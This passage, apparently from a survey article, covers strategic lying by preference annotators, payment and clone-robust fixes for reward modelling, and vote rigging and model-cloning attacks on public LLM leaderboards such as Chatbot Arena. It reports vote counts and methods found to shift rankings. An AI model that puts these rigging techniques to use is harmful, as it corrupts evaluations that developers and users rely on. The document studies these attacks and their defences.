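The result consists of two bounds, given here without constants and logarithmic factors. If there are d features and k annotators who each make n comparisons, no annotator can gain more than about κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ is smaller when the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Quadrupling n therefore halves this bound. The loss in average utility is at most about √(d/k) + κ′k√(d/n), where κ′ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which takes eight times as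 many labels in total.

The √(d/k) term relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which is reasonable when weights are spread evenly around a centre. But if two thirds of annotators give a feature a weight of 0 and the rest give it 3, the average is 1 while the median stays near 0 however many take part. Using the median to limit the effect of exaggeration therefore also discounts minorities who really do care more.

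### Paying for honest reports

Other researchers use payments to discourage lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods modelled on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that their report imposes on others. In the two-annotator example, annotator 1 gets a utility of 1/2 by reporting honestly and pays nothing. The lie would raise that utility to 3/4 but lower annotator 2's by 1/2. Annotator 1 would have to pay for that loss and would be left with only 1/4. The mechanism works only if the developer can convert utility into money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

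The survey also covers payments for subjective judgments that nobody can check. Paying annotators when they agree is simple, but someone with a minority view would earn more by reporting the majority's. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict what others will answer. They earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

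A developer can also train the aggregation rule to discourage lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes auction rules that are neural networks trained with a penalty on regret, the most that anyone could gain by misreporting. Estimating regret requires a search algorithm to find the most profitable lie, and if the search misses it, the rule will seem harder to manipulate than it is.

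This work is mostly about what people could gain by lying, with little evidence on how often paid annotators lie. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison may have no stake in the model's behaviour. The incentive to lie is clearer when a company asks users or interest groups for feedback on political questions, or when votes affect a product's reputation.

### Copies and the order of comparisons

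Adding a copy of a response can change the winner just as a lie can. Suppose the five annotators first compare only a and b, and a wins by three votes to two. A supporter of b then adds c, a slightly worse version of b. Everyone ranks the responses honestly: the three who prefer a rank them a, b, c, and the two who prefer b rank them b, c, a. These are the same five rankings as after the lie, so b wins with seven points, against six for a and two for c.

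In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) argue that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change any existing score, and that the copy and its original should get nearly equal scores. They prove that standard reward modelling does not guarantee this, even when the developer knows the exact share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. To fix this, they weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

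In one illustration, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added close to the third, those two have weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their combined weight is slightly more than the third had alone, and the other two weights hardly change.

The guarantee assumes that annotators' preferences change gradually between similar responses, so that annotators split about evenly between near-copies. The clumsy draft d doesn't fit this assumption, because every annotator prefers c to d. Suppose we give c and d each half the weight of a and of b. Answers a and b then tie again, as they did before d was added, but c stays ahead because its unanimous win over d still counts. If annotators were evenly split between c and d, all four answers would tie.

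Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model simulated annotators who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Standard training gave descriptions about romance the highest average score on the original data, but descriptions about art came first after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave about the same averages both times. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Halpern and colleagues add that the developer still has to define when two responses are close. Someone trying to exploit the method could look for wordings that count as distant under that definition but give the same answer.

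Protection against copies depends on the rule, not on whether the developer asks for a full ranking. In the five-annotator case, the copy changes the Borda winner and also reverses a and b in the Borda ranking. Ranked pairs keeps a ahead of b whether the developer wants a ranking or only a winner.

The order of comparisons, by contrast, matters only when a selector skips some of them. In a sequential scan, whoever sets the order can make any member of the top cycle win, even the clumsy draft d in the earlier example.

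Voters can exploit the order too. Suppose the three annotators vote on a against b, and then on the winner against c. If they vote honestly, a beats b and then loses to c, annotator 1's last choice. If annotator 1 instead votes for b in the first round, b wins that round and then beats c, which gives annotator 1 their second choice. Drawing the order at random after collecting the judgments stops anyone from choosing it and makes strategic votes harder to plan.

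When the judge's verdicts form a cycle, a program that sorts answers by comparing only some pairs can return different rankings for different starting orders. A ranking computed from all the pairs doesn't depend on the starting order.

### Vote rigging on public leaderboards

The best measurements of manipulation come from public leaderboards for language models. On Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena and then Arena), a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one. The platform fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and uses them to produce a full ranking of the models. This is a scoring rule over many options, as in Dai and Fleisig's argument.

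A few votes can decide which model leads that ranking. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so the result shows how close the scores were, not that anyone had rigged them. MT-Bench was more robust, and changing its leader required removing 40 of its 2,400 judgments by language models.

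Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added rigged votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Any chosen model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so if only those are rigged, gaining a single place could take more than 10,000 interactions with the site. But the models' scores depend on each other, so votes on other models also affect the chosen one. When the researchers rigged those too, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation a model rose 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes would have raised it by one.

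*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates, also from a simulation, that altering the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. That figure counts only votes in comparisons thought to include the chosen model, whereas Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker has to go through. The researchers worked with the platform on defences that make an attack harder, including login requirements and tests to keep out automated voters.

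*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the Borda count. Its tests used more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Fleisig is one of the two researchers who earlier called strategic behaviour a less pressing concern for scoring rules.

| Method | Limit in the test | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged votes, chosen by recomputing the scores each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
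| Rigged votes, chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Adding copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |

Ten thousand votes is about a tenth of this dataset, so a platform might notice manipulation on the scale that the largest rises required. Rises of two or three places often required less than 2% of the votes. Adding copies usually raised a model by one to seven places, but one model went from 19th to fourth. As in the five-annotator example, a model rises when it beats the added copies and its rivals often lose to them. Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by choosing prompts that suited those models, such as prompts in a language the model handled well. Combining methods raised a model by as many as 45 places.

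Copies can help even if all voters are honest and share the same preferences. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to chance, because each model gets a limited number of votes and the differences between models are small. The top model on Arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th. If two companies each enter one equally good model, each has an even chance of coming first. If one of them enters its model twice, its chance rises to two thirds. More votes don't remove this advantage when the models are exactly equal, but if one is even slightly better, enough votes will put it first, with or without copies. The Borda count's sensitivity to copies comes from disagreement between voters, so more votes don't remove it.

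Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, the platform gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. If a company enters two copies of a model and the lower-ranked copy scores higher by luck, both get the higher-ranked copy's score, so the extra copy doesn't improve the company's chance of winning. With s votes per pair of models, a company can gain at most on the order of 1/√s by entering copies.

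A leaderboard that showed only the best model would remove the reward for climbing from 19th place to fourth. But it would not make first place harder to rig, because the platform would compute the winner from the same scores.
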